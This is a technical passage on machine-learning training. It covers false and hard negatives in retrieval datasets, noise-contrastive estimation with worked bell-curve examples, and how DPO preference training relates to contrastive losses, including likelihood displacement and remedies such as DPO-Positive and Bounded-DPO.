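Thakur and colleagues used language models to judge each passage instead. They started with about 680,000 training examples from seven datasets. Each example had a query, labelled positives and mined negatives. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, compared the negatives with the query and the positives and flagged any that seemed relevant. The more expensive GPT-4o then rechecked the flagged examples.

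Examples with at least one detected false negative made up 67% of MS MARCO, 33% of Natural Questions, 6% of HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, and 3% of SciDocsRR, a set of scientific papers. The MS MARCO figure is not comparable to Qu and colleagues' 70%, because Qu and colleagues counted passages, whereas Thakur and colleagues counted queries, each with about 25 mined negatives. Of all the affected examples, 58% had one false negative and 19% had two, so false negatives were a small minority of the mined passages, probably less than a tenth.

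They then trained two search models on different versions of the data. The table gives the average nDCG@10 over 16 search benchmarks from the BEIR collection. This measure scores the top ten results from 0 to 1, with more credit for relevant documents nearer the top.

| Treatment of the detected false negatives | E5 (110 million parameters) | Qwen2.5-7B (7.6 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them as negatives | 0.508 | 0.504 |
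| Delete them | 0.511 | 0.502 |
| Relabel them as positives | 0.515 | 0.518 |

Deleting the false negatives made almost no difference, and the larger model did slightly worse, which suggests that they weren't doing serious damage. Relabelling them as positives helped both models, but the extra positives may explain most of the gain. On five specialized subjects, including law and finance, the larger model followed the same pattern, scoring 0.348 with the original labels, 0.348 after deletion and 0.365 after relabelling. The smaller model did gain from deletion on these subjects, from 0.368 to 0.374, but it gained more from relabelling, reaching 0.386.

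Extra positives can also help when the data is unlabelled. *How to Train Your DRAGON* (2023) describes a search model that learns from the rankings of several existing systems, called teachers. In one experiment, the queries were sentences cropped from MS MARCO passages. Treating each teacher's top ten passages as positives, instead of only the top one, raised the reciprocal-rank score from 0.331 to 0.366. The method takes its negatives from ranks 45 to 50, far below where the hardest negatives would be found.

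The small effect of deletion is less surprising given how few of the mined passages were false negatives. Mining did severe damage in Qu and colleagues' experiment, where false negatives may have made up a much larger share. The harm from mining thus seems to depend heavily on the dataset and on how highly the negatives are ranked.

The judge's errors may also have limited the benefit. Three people labelled 670 query-negative pairs, and GPT-4o's agreement with them had a Cohen's kappa of 0.39 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o-mini's was 0.32. One question asked whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* is a food magazine, and GPT-4o wrongly flagged a passage about *Food & Wine*. The passage is a good hard negative, so deleting it removes useful training data. In another example, the original label was wrong. The question asked when the leading professional ice hockey league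 began. The passage labelled positive mentioned 1997, the year one of the league's teams was founded, while a passage labelled negative gave the correct year, 1917.

*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar repair with open models. The program extracts the part of each passage that answers the query, if there is one, then ranks the extracts. It relabels negatives that rank above the labelled positive as positives, and removes lower-ranked negatives that still contain an answer. Passages without an answer stay as negatives. For a search model built on Mistral-7B, removal alone raised the BEIR average only from 0.546 to 0.547. Relabelling alone gave 0.551, and the two together gave 0.554. This agrees with Thakur and colleagues' finding that deletion alone does little.

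A poor judge can make the data worse. Choi and colleagues report that labels from Qwen3-8B, the smallest model they used as a judge, lowered the E5 model's average score from 0.508 to 0.501. Qwen3-8B relabelled or removed 70% of the mined negatives, while the 32-billion-parameter version changed 38% and agreed better with human judges. The E5 results need some caution because all 16 entries in the relabelling column match those that Thakur and colleagues had already published for deleting negatives.

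### Do hard negatives help once the labels are right?

If wrong labels are the main problem with very hard negatives, better labels should let a designer use harder ones. Robinson and colleagues tested something close to this. When they trained image encoders without labels, raising β did not always improve the encoders. They then used class labels to choose the positives, so that each was a true example of the anchor's class instead of an altered copy of the anchor, but left the negatives unlabelled. With this change, accuracy rose steadily with β until it levelled off.

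Their explanation is that altered copies of one photograph represent its class poorly, so the correction removes only some of the false negatives, and the remaining ones do more damage as β rises. True positives make the correction more accurate. The encoder also learns directly from them that two different photographs of a dog belong together. That could raise accuracy at every value of β, but it does not obviously explain why high values stopped being harmful. The share ρ was still too small in this experiment, so that error seems to have mattered less than using altered copies to represent the anchor's class.

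Qu and colleagues' results also support this, since filtered hard negatives (0.364) beat having none (0.333). But their strict filter probably removed many of the hardest true negatives along with the false ones, so some of the improvement over the unfiltered score of 0.260 may have come from using easier negatives. Xuan and colleagues' photographs avoid this ambiguity because they came with class labels. After a change to the loss prevented collapse, the hardest negatives beat semi-hard ones on hotels, cars and clothing.

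Negatives of intermediate hardness therefore seem to work best in contrastive learning partly because labels are unreliable, and the best level of hardness rises as the labels improve. Premise 2 holds when unlabelled items are used as negatives and some of them are actually positives, but a near miss that someone has checked is a true negative however close it is to the positive.

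## How close the noise should be to the data in noise-contrastive estimation

With reliable labels, harder negatives seem to keep helping. Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), from which InfoNCE developed, allows a cleaner test of this idea because its labels are correct by design, and in simple cases one can calculate exactly how the distance between positives and negatives affects the result.

### Recovering a distribution from a classifier

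Many statistical models give every possible item x a positive weight that is only proportional to its probability. Computing the probability itself requires dividing by the total weight of all possible items, and there are far too many possible images or sentences to add up. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a model, needs that total. In *Noise-contrastive estimation*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) proposed a way to fit such models without computing it.

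The designer first picks a noise distribution with a known density p_n(x), such as a bell curve, and draws as many noise samples as there are data samples. A classifier then learns to tell the two sets apart. Its estimate of the probability that x came from the data must take the form

h(x) = σ( log p_θ(x) − log p_n(x) )

where p_θ is the model that the designer wants to fit and θ stands for its parameters. The loss is the usual one for a classifier with two classes:

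L = −½ · (average of log h(x) over the data) − ½ · (average of log(1 − h(x)) over the noise)

Let p_d be the true density of the data. Among samples that land near a point x, the share that came from the data is p_d(x) / (p_d(x) + p_n(x)), which equals σ( log p_d(x) − log p_n(x) ). The loss is lowest when h(x) matches this share everywhere. Then log p_θ − log p_n equals log p_d − log p_n, the *log density ratio*. The known noise density p_n appears on both sides, so it cancels and leaves p_θ = p_d.

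The classifier learns the missing total as one more parameter. If the model's weights are all twice as large as they should be, h(x) overstates the odds of data by a factor of two at every point, and the loss rises. Maximum likelihood can't learn the scale this way, because making the weights larger would always raise the likelihood.

### Two bell curves

Suppose the data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the noise follows N(k,1). The log density ratio is then k²/2 − kx, so the best classifier guesses "data" whenever x is below k/2. It is right about 69% of the time at k = 1, 84% at k = 2 and 99.9% at k = 6.

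High accuracy is a bad sign here, because a classifier can separate distant noise from the data even if it has learned little about the data's shape. Suppose the model puts the mean of the data at −1 instead of 0. With noise at k = 1, this error lowers the classifier's accuracy from 69.1% to 67.1%. At k = 6, it lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, because nearly every sample is still on the correct side of the boundary.

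The table shows the squared error of the estimated mean for large samples, calculated with a standard formula, as a multiple of the squared error of maximum likelihood on the same data. The calculation assumes equal numbers of data and noise samples and a model in which only the mean is unknown.

| Distance k between data and noise | Accuracy of the best classifier | Squared error relative to maximum likelihood |
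|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 69% | 1.9 |
| 1.4 | 76% | 1.85 |
| 2 | 84% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 93% | 3.2 |
| 6 | 99.9% | 52 |

The error is lowest at an intermediate distance, and it rises much more when the noise is too far from the data than when it is too close. Noise that coincides with the data is only slightly worse than the best noise in the table. Noise at k = 6 would need about 28 times as many samples to do equally well. Extra noise samples can make up for a poor choice of noise. Gutmann notes in *NCE and its Generalizations* that NCE tends to perform as well as maximum likelihood for any valid noise distribution as the number of noise samples per data sample grows. But distant noise may need far too many.

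### Distant noise and flat losses

Researchers had often seen NCE fail with distant noise, but it was unclear whether they needed more data or a better training procedure. Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, proved that the training procedure alone can cause this failure. They studied the same two bell curves, with the model starting at the noise distribution and the normalizing constant also unknown. They used the exact average loss, as if the data were unlimited.

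The loss starts at log 2, about 0.69, and its minimum is between half and twice exp(−k²/8), which is a few millionths at k = 10. The loss is very flat around the correct parameters, with a curvature of at most k/√(2π) times the same exponential factor. To reach them, gradient descent has to cross a surrounding ring where the gradient is also exponentially small. With ordinary step sizes, the number of steps grows exponentially with k². Newton's method, which adjusts each step to the curvature of the loss, has the same problem at its standard step size.

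*Normalized gradient descent* fixes this problem by dividing the gradient by its own length, so even a tiny gradient produces a full-size step. Liu and colleagues showed that this gets within a distance δ of the correct parameters in a number of steps that grows no faster than k⁶/δ². For a wider family of distributions, they could guarantee a similar result only by also replacing the logarithmic loss with an exponential one, which can be numerically unstable when the noise is far from the data. After 100 updates on bell-curve data, normalized descent came much closer to the true parameters than ordinary descent. It also lowered the loss faster on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

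### Distant noise and scarce samples

Better optimization can't supply information that the samples lack. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) demonstrated this in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. Their problem had a single unknown parameter, so they could search a grid of values for the lowest loss. The data followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one millionth, and the noise followed one with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 samples, the value with the lowest loss was still far from the true one. In the range they tested, an exponential increase in the number of samples reduced the error only linearly.

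They call this problem a *density chasm*. In their experiments, it appeared when the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from data to noise, the average of log(p_d/p_n) over the data, exceeded about 20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For the two bell curves the divergence is k²/2, so noise at k = 6 gives 18 nats, close to that limit. Divergences add up across independent dimensions, and divergences of hundreds of nats are common for images.

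Rhodes and colleagues divide a wide gap into smaller ones. They create intermediate datasets by blending data samples with noise samples in changing proportions, and train a classifier on each neighbouring pair. With two intermediate distributions, p₁ and p₂, the full ratio is

p_d / p_n = (p_d / p₁) · (p₁ / p₂) · (p₂ / p_n)

The method is called telescoping because the intermediate terms cancel. For noise at k = 6, the method's blending rule can produce intermediate curves centred on 2 and 4. The best classifier for each neighbouring pair is then right 84% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the full gap. The three log ratios are 2 − 2x, 6 − 2x and 10 − 2x, which add up to 18 − 6x, the log ratio for the full gap.

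In the problem with the very narrow bell curve, the chain of classifiers did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. Rhodes and colleagues also compared the two methods on MNIST with several kinds of noise, using an estimate of the average number of bits needed to encode each pixel (lower is better). With bell-curve noise, the noise alone scored 2.01 bits, a single classifier 1.99 and the chain 1.35. With noise from a neural network that already imitated the digits well, the noise alone scored 1.12, a single classifier 1.10 and the chain 1.09. Intermediate steps help a great deal when the noise is crude, but hardly at all when it is already close to the data.

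Reversibly transforming the data cannot replace these steps. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) points out that such a transformation leaves the density ratio unchanged, so it cannot bring the two distributions closer together. Blending also has trouble when the regions that the two distributions occupy barely overlap, which *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) calls a support chasm. Its method adds randomness to the intermediate samples so that they cover more of the space between those regions.

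### Why the best noise differs from the data

Distant noise may make the task too easy, but the hardest task is generally not the best one either. The task is hardest when the noise has the same distribution as the data, because no classifier can then tell them apart. *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen, 2022) describes the belief that such noise is best as a widespread assumption and shows that it is generally false. When the paper's authors estimated the mean of a bell curve using noise of the same width, the best noise was centred to one side of the data, and either side worked equally well. When they estimated the variance, the best noise had 3.84 times the variance of the data.

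They also derived the best noise without restricting its shape. When noise samples far outnumber data samples, its density is proportional to

p_d(x) · | slope of log p_θ(x) with respect to θ |

for a model with one parameter, with the slope taken at the true value. The best noise therefore falls where data are common and where the density responds strongly to a change in the parameter. For the mean of N(0,1), the slope is x. The best noise then has two humps, which peak at −1 and 1, and a density of zero at the centre. A slight shift of the mean barely changes the height of the curve at its centre, so samples there say almost nothing about where the mean is.

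Compared with noise identical to the data, this noise reduces the error beyond that of maximum likelihood by about 36%. That extra error is already small when there are many noise samples, so the practical gain may be modest. The formula also requires knowing the data distribution, which is what the designer is trying to learn. Chehab and colleagues tested the formula only on bell curves with one unknown parameter and acknowledge that it would be hard to use with larger models.

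NCE has no false negatives, because the label "noise" only records where a sample came from, which is known when the sample is drawn. In text search, by contrast, a text labeled "negative" may actually be relevant. Suppose noise from N(1,1) produces the value 0.1, which would be an ordinary data point. The best classifier gives it about a 60% chance of being data, but the label "noise" is still correct. The loss already accounts for this overlap, because it is lowest when the classifier gives the right probability at each point.

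An intermediate distance can therefore be best even when every label is right. But in the table, noise that is too close raises the error only about 8% above the best value, whereas a false negative trains a search model to rank a correct answer lower. NCE supports the warning against easy negatives much more strongly than the warning against hard ones.

### Rejected responses as noise

DPO also trains a model to tell two sources apart if the chosen responses come from one source and the rejected responses from another. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out the result of this training. For a given prompt, let π_w be the distribution of the chosen responses and π_l that of the rejected ones. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws, Theorem 4.3 in their paper gives the model that minimizes the DPO loss:

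π(y) ∝ ( π_w(y) / π_l(y) )^(1/β) · π_ref(y)

where π_ref and β are the reference model and the penalty strength from the DPO loss.

Pan and colleagues prove this by differentiating the loss, but there is a shorter route. Take two responses, a and b, without knowing which one was chosen. The probability that a came from the chosen source and b from the rejected source is proportional to π_w(a)·π_l(b), and the probability of the reverse is proportional to π_w(b)·π_l(a). The chance that a is the chosen response is therefore

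σ( log( π_w(a) / π_l(a) ) − log( π_w(b) / π_l(b) ) )

The model estimates this chance as σ of the difference between the two implicit rewards, and the DPO loss is lowest when the estimate is exact for every pair. Each implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), must then equal log(π_w/π_l) plus a constant. Solving for π gives the theorem.

The derivation doesn't assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. A response gets a high reward because it is much more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, whether or not any reader would prefer it. For example, if a stronger model wrote the chosen responses and used more bullet points than the weaker model that wrote the rejected ones, bullet points raise the reward.

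The table works through a prompt with only three possible answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, π_ref | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Chosen responses, π_w | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Result with π_l = π_ref and β = 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Result with π_l = π_ref and β = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Result with π_l = π_ref and β = 0.1 | about 0 | about 0 | about 1 |
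| Result with π_l = π_w and any β | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

With β = 1 and rejected responses drawn from the reference model, DPO reproduces the distribution of the chosen responses exactly. The rejected responses serve as the noise, and the score log π − log π_ref has the same form as NCE's log p_θ − log p_n. Smaller values of β exaggerate the difference between the chosen and rejected distributions. Pan and colleagues report that developers often set β between 0.03 and 0.1. At the exact minimum of the loss, values that small would put almost all the probability on answer C.

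Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, reach the same correspondence from the other direction. They start from a version of NCE in which the classifier picks out the one data sample in a group of otherwise noise samples. With a single negative, this loss reduces to the DPO loss, as the search loss does, and the rejected response is the noise sample. The distribution they fit to the chosen responses is the noise density multiplied by (π/π_ref)^β. If the noise density is π_l, setting this product proportional to π_w and solving for π gives the formula of Pan and colleagues.

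### When the noise density is missing from the loss

In the last row of the table, the chosen and rejected responses have the same distribution, so the ratio π_w/π_l is 1 for every answer and the best model under DPO is the unchanged reference model. NCE with noise identical to the data would still recover the data distribution, with only twice the squared error of maximum likelihood in the bell-curve example.

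The difference arises because NCE's loss contains the true noise density and DPO's doesn't. Under both losses, the best classifier is at 50% and the best score is zero for every item. NCE's score is log p_θ − log p_n, so a score of zero means that p_θ equals p_n. Since the designer knows p_n, this identifies the data distribution completely. DPO's score is β log(π/π_ref), and π_ref stays the same whatever the source of the rejected responses, so a score of zero means only that π equals π_ref. In Chen and colleagues' derivation, the noise density multiplies every candidate's weight and doesn't affect the candidate probabilities, so it drops out of the loss.

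If a designer knew π_l and used it in place of π_ref, with β = 1, this would be ordinary NCE, and the minimizer would be π_w for any rejected source that can produce all the chosen responses. Standard DPO doesn't do this, so the rejected source affects the minimizer, whereas in NCE it affects only how accurately and quickly training finds the minimizer.

An example with normal distributions shows the size of this effect. Suppose responses vary along a single scale, the reference model follows N(0,1), the chosen responses follow N(1,1), and the rejected responses follow N(1 − g,1), where g is the gap between the chosen and rejected means. The formula then gives a model centred on g/β. With β = 1 and the same chosen responses each time, a gap of 1 centres the model on the chosen responses, a gap of 0.5 moves it halfway there, and a gap of 3 moves it well past them, to 3.

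Pan and colleagues nevertheless argue that the quality of the rejected responses often matters little, and their experiments mostly support this. If two rejected sources differ only on answers the chosen source almost never gives, they can produce similar ratios, and so similar models. This argument doesn't apply to the bell-curve example, where moving the rejected source also changes the ratio on common answers.

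The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution, conditions that real training may not meet. The independence condition holds when a strong and a weak model each answer the prompt separately, but fails when the rejected response is a corrupted copy of the chosen one or when a judge picks the better of two answers. If the weak model would almost never write the strong model's answers, the ratio becomes enormous and cannot be estimated well from limited data, for the reasons that Rhodes and colleagues found. Developers also stop training after a limited number of steps, so the formula is probably a better guide to the direction in which a preference dataset moves the model than to how far it moves.

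## Where a rejected response behaves like a negative and where it does not

In Premise 3, the chosen response corresponds to the positive and the rejected response to the negative. The contrastive and DPO losses have the same form and weight examples by the same rule. But DPO gives every pair the same weight when training begins, however easy the pair looks, and it can lower the probability of the chosen response.

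### A shared loss and a shared weight

The algebra behind premise 3 showed that the search loss with a single negative has the form of the DPO loss. With one negative and temperature τ, InfoNCE is −log σ( (s⁺ − s⁻) / τ ), which is the DPO loss if each score is log(π/π_ref) for its response and β is 1/τ. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) also reduces InfoNCE to a pairwise loss when the data consist of preferences. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Zuo and colleagues (2023) used the same idea to train simulated robots. Their anchor is the policy, the network that chooses the robot's movements. The positive is the stretch of movement that a person preferred, and the negative is the other stretch.

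The gradients match too. Write m for the model margin. The slope of −log σ(m) is −σ(−m), and m changes only through the two log-probabilities, so the gradient of the DPO loss on one pair is

−β · σ(−m) · [ ∇ log π(y_c | x) − ∇ log π(y_r | x) ]

The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and σ(−m) sets how strongly. This weight equals the softmax probability that InfoNCE would assign to a single negative. The table shows how the weight falls as the margin m grows. It also shows how much the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one must have grown since the start of training to produce each margin when β is 0.1.

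| Model margin | Weight σ(−m) | Growth in the odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | none |
| 1 | 0.27 | about 22,000-fold |
| 2 | 0.12 | about 490 million-fold |
| 4 | 0.018 | about 2 × 10¹⁷-fold |

The odds in the last column are for whole responses, so a 22,000-fold change over a 200-word response requires an average shift of only about 5% per word.

A pair with a margin of 4 therefore has about one twenty-eighth of the weight of a pair at 0, so premise 1 holds for a preference loss. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO without this weight could make the language model degenerate. A reward model's loss has the same weight, with m as the difference between the model's two scores.

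### Equal weights at the start

A search model scores a passage using only its own embeddings. If the encoder already places the passage on potato farming far from the question about *The Lord of the Rings*, that negative contributes almost no gradient from the first batch onward.

DPO measures each response against the reference model, and training normally begins from a copy of that model. Both implicit rewards are then β log 1, or zero. As *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization* (2024) notes, the margin starts at 0, so every pair starts with a weight of one half. This is true even if the starting model gives a correct answer a million times the probability of a garbled one, because DPO subtracts the reference model's log-ratio, which is identical.

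An easy pair in DPO thus loses its gradient only after the model has learned it. How soon that happens depends on the bracket in the gradient. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) calculate in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* that in one small training step the margin grows in proportion to the squared length of the bracket. Two responses that share most of their words tend to have similar gradients, which makes the bracket short, so the pair probably keeps its weight for longer. Pairs with large and consistent differences probably reach high margins early, and premise 1 applies to them from then on. If developers run several rounds of DPO and replace the reference model with the latest version before each round, all the margins return to zero when the round starts.

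Reward models have no reference to subtract. Developers often build a reward model by adding a new final layer to a language model, so its first margins depend on that layer's starting values and are a poor measure of quality. In both kinds of training, a wide quality gap does not guarantee a small gradient.

### Judged comparisons and a movable positive

Most negatives in a search dataset are unchecked, but a rejected response has usually lost a comparison judged by a person or a model. Gap-built pairs, which match a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, are closer to the search case because the designer assumes, without checking, that the stronger model's answer is better.

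A false negative is also more clearly an error than a doubtful preference label is. If a passage gives the right year but is labeled a negative, the label is wrong, and a careful reader would say so. If two explanations of why the sky is blue are almost equally good, ranking either one first isn't plainly a mistake. Suppose 55% of readers prefer the first. With labels from many readers, the loss on this pair is lowest at a margin of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, which is the quality gap under the Bradley-Terry model. The rate of disagreement therefore indicates the size of the gap. A dataset with one label per pair doesn't record that rate, so the model can learn the size of the gap only from similar pairs.

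A rejected response need not be bad, since DPO lowers its probability relative to the chosen response even when both are excellent. Zhu and colleagues consider how a negative is defined to be the main difference between their method and image contrastive learning. Image contrastive learning uses an altered copy of a picture as a positive, whereas their method uses the answer to an altered picture as the rejected response.

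The designer of a preference pair picks the chosen response as well as the rejected one. In search, engineers normally keep the labelled passage fixed while they try harder or easier negatives. On a ten-point scale, a pair rated 9 and 6 has the same quality gap as one rated 5 and 2, but its chosen response is much better, which may matter more than the gap. Contrastive experiments that hold the positive fixed can't be used to predict the effect of changing both responses.

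### How the chosen response can lose probability

A language model's probabilities for all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1. If the rejected response loses probability, other responses must gain it, and the DPO loss doesn't specify which ones.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, and β is 1. Raising the chosen response to 0.8 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.41, and so does cutting the rejected response to 0.05. A model that gives them 0.04 and 0.001 has an even lower loss, 0.10, even though the chosen response is a tenth as probable as before and almost 96% of the probability is on responses outside the pair. An and colleagues had noticed the same weakness with robots, since a policy could move away from both the chosen and the rejected stretches of movement without penalty. They multiplied the negative's distance by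 a factor below 1, so that the score falls when both distances grow.

The average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall even as the loss improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report the problem.

The fixed total of 1 can't explain displacement on its own. If training could adjust the score of each response separately, DPO would raise the chosen response's score, lower the rejected one's and leave the rest alone, and the chosen response would always gain probability. It can lose probability because all responses share the same network weights. Write g_c and g_r for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Yuan and colleagues show that one small step changes them by approximately

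chosen: C · ( ‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r )

rejected: C · ( g_c·g_r − ‖g_r‖² )

where C is the step size times β times the weight σ(−m). If ‖g_c‖² is 4, ‖g_r‖² is 9 and the product g_c·g_r is 2, the chosen response gains 2C and the rejected one loses 7C, as intended. If the product is 5, the chosen response loses C and the rejected one loses 4C. The margin still grows, so the loss still improves. When the chosen gradient is the longer of the two, a large product can instead make both responses more probable. Yuan and colleagues observed both patterns when they trained models to summarize online posts, and they report that the rejected gradient is often the longer one.

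This coupling has a parallel in contrastive learning. Xuan and colleagues saw a collapse even with reliable labels, when pulling an anchor towards its positive also pulled a close negative along.

Some displacement is harmless. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews an argument that the log-probability of chosen responses must fall. The average of log(π/π_ref) over the reference model's own samples is never above zero, so if the chosen responses resemble those samples, their average log-probability cannot rise. This argument is weaker in practice because chosen responses are usually the better samples. A fall can also accompany improvement. In the earlier bell-curve example with a gap of 3, the best model under the density-ratio formula moves so far past the chosen responses that their average log-probability drops by 1.5. Razin and colleagues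 call displacement *benign* if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse.

### Similar pairs with correct labels

Pal and colleagues (2024), who proposed a modified loss called DPO-Positive, observed that chosen responses lost probability when the two responses in each pair were only a few edits apart, as Yuan and colleagues report. One example is a mathematical solution paired with a copy that has one wrong digit. The text before the digit is identical in both, so DPO's updates to it cancel. After the digit, DPO raises the probability of each word where it follows the correct digit and lowers the probability of the same word where it follows the wrong one.

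When the same word appears in both responses, training can push it down in the rejected response harder than it pushes it up in the preferred one. A language model computes a score for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) and converts the scores into probabilities. Raising a token's log-probability pushes its score up with a strength of 1 − p, where p is its current probability, and lowering it pushes the score down with the same strength. Suppose two solutions differ in one digit, and the next word has a probability of 0.95 after the correct digit and 0.70 after the wrong one. The upward push is then 0.05 and the downward push 0.30. Because the two contexts are almost the same, the network can hardly change the word's probability in one without changing it in the other. The word therefore probably becomes less likely in both, which lowers the probability of the correct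 solution even though the pair is labeled correctly.

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement doesn't require long responses. They trained models on one prompt at a time, where each prompt contained a statement and asked the model to agree or disagree in a single token. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of that exact "Yes" token from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was benign because the gains went to other spellings of "yes".

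Their explanation starts from how a model scores a token, which is by taking the product of the token's vector and a *hidden state*, the network's internal summary of the text so far. Training on one pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, so whatever the two vectors have in common cancels. The table shows one such step with invented vectors, whose first number stands for negation and second for plainness. The hidden state moves in the direction (1, 1) − (1.5, 0) = (−0.5, 1).

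| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (1, 1) | +0.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Never (rejected) | (1.5, 0) | −0.75 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | +1.5 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

"No" pulls ahead of "Never", as the label demands, but "Yes" gains more than either because its vector fits the remaining difference best.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. Let H_c be the sum of the hidden states along the chosen response and H_r the sum along the rejected one. The score is

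H_c·H_r − ‖H_c‖²

and a high value predicts displacement. To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's CHES score, the more its chosen responses fell, without exception, while chosen responses in the lowest group rose. Ranking the pairs by the number of edits between the responses did not predict displacement. Few edits may therefore be a poor warning sign in ordinary chat data, where near-copies like the two solutions above are probably rare. The CHES score is also partly a measure of length, since high-scoring pairs often have a rejected response longer than the chosen one.

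In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained two models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two answers per request from each model, labelled refusals as better than compliance and used a reward model to break ties. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so training lowered the probability of a refusal whichever answer was rejected. DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so the drop can't have come mainly from preferring the wrong refusal.

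Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. That filter favoured pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer, so it widened the quality gap as well as reducing similarity, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. Similarity and quality gap are still different properties, since a solution with one wrong digit is nearly identical to the correct one but much worse, while two equally good poems may have almost no words in common. Displacement is therefore a reason to avoid small gaps only where they come from similar responses. The risk may be greater in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several reports that DPO harms mathematical reasoning and points out that only a few responses to such problems are correct, so there are few good responses for the displaced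 probability to move to.

### Improbable rejected responses

Very poor rejected responses carry a different risk. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a *squeezing effect*, in which pushing down one output moves probability mostly to the output that was already most likely. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and training pushes down only the last. A step of size 1 on the scores lowers the last token's score by 0.95 and raises each of the others by its own probability. The new probabilities are about 0.71, 0.21, 0.07 and 0.01. The second and third tokens lose probability although neither was rejected, and their losses account for about two thirds of the first token's gain. If training pushes down the second token instead, the losses of the third and fourth tokens account for only about a sixth of the first token's gain. The effect is therefore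 worse when the rejected output is already improbable.

In DPO, the term that raises the chosen response's probability cancels this effect at the first token where the two responses differ. Nothing cancels it at later tokens of the rejected response, and it can spread to the chosen response through shared weights.

*As Simple as Fine-tuning* (2024) says that the weight σ(−m) limits how far the probability of the rejected response falls. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, argues that this limit is often too weak for "easy negatives", whose gradient can stay large and noisy even when the loss is small. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) likewise warns that the margin m alone can mislead, and reduces the gradient on rejected responses that have become extremely improbable. At the start of training, every weight is one half, so the weight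 cannot distinguish these responses from others.

An easy negative in a search model mostly wastes a place in the batch, whereas an improbable rejected response can do damage. This gives designers a reason, beyond premise 1, to avoid some very poor rejected responses. The reason applies only to improbable responses, and a fluent wrong answer can be far worse than the chosen response but still highly probable.

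### Limiting the influence of the rejected response

DPO-Positive discourages displacement by subtracting a penalty, λ · max(0, −r_c), from the model margin in the loss, where r_c is the chosen response's implicit reward and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty applies only when the chosen response is less probable than under the reference model. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh et al., 2025) argues that training can still offset the penalty by lowering the rejected response further. In a small simulation with four prompts, DPO-Positive stopped the chosen responses from falling but hardly raised them, and some responses outside the pairs gained probability.

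A second remedy adds an ordinary imitation loss on the chosen response. Its weight stays constant while DPO's shrinks as the margin grows, so the imitation loss gradually dominates. Cho and colleagues point out that with common settings (β = 0.1 and an imitation weight of 1), the imitation loss already pushes up the chosen response's probability at least ten times as hard as DPO does.

Their own method, *Bounded-DPO*, keeps the DPO loss but replaces the rejected response's probability π(y_r | x) with a mixture:

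λ · π(y_r | x) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(y_r | x)

Here λ lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.5 in the main experiments. At that setting, if the reference model gives the rejected response a probability of 0.1, the mixture cannot fall below 0.05. Reducing the rejected response's probability to zero then improves the ratio by at most a factor of two, and any further improvement has to come from raising the probability of the chosen response. For a single pair, this also limits displacement. As long as the loss stays at or below its starting value, the ratio of the chosen probability to the mixture stays at or above its starting value, so the chosen response keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its original probability.

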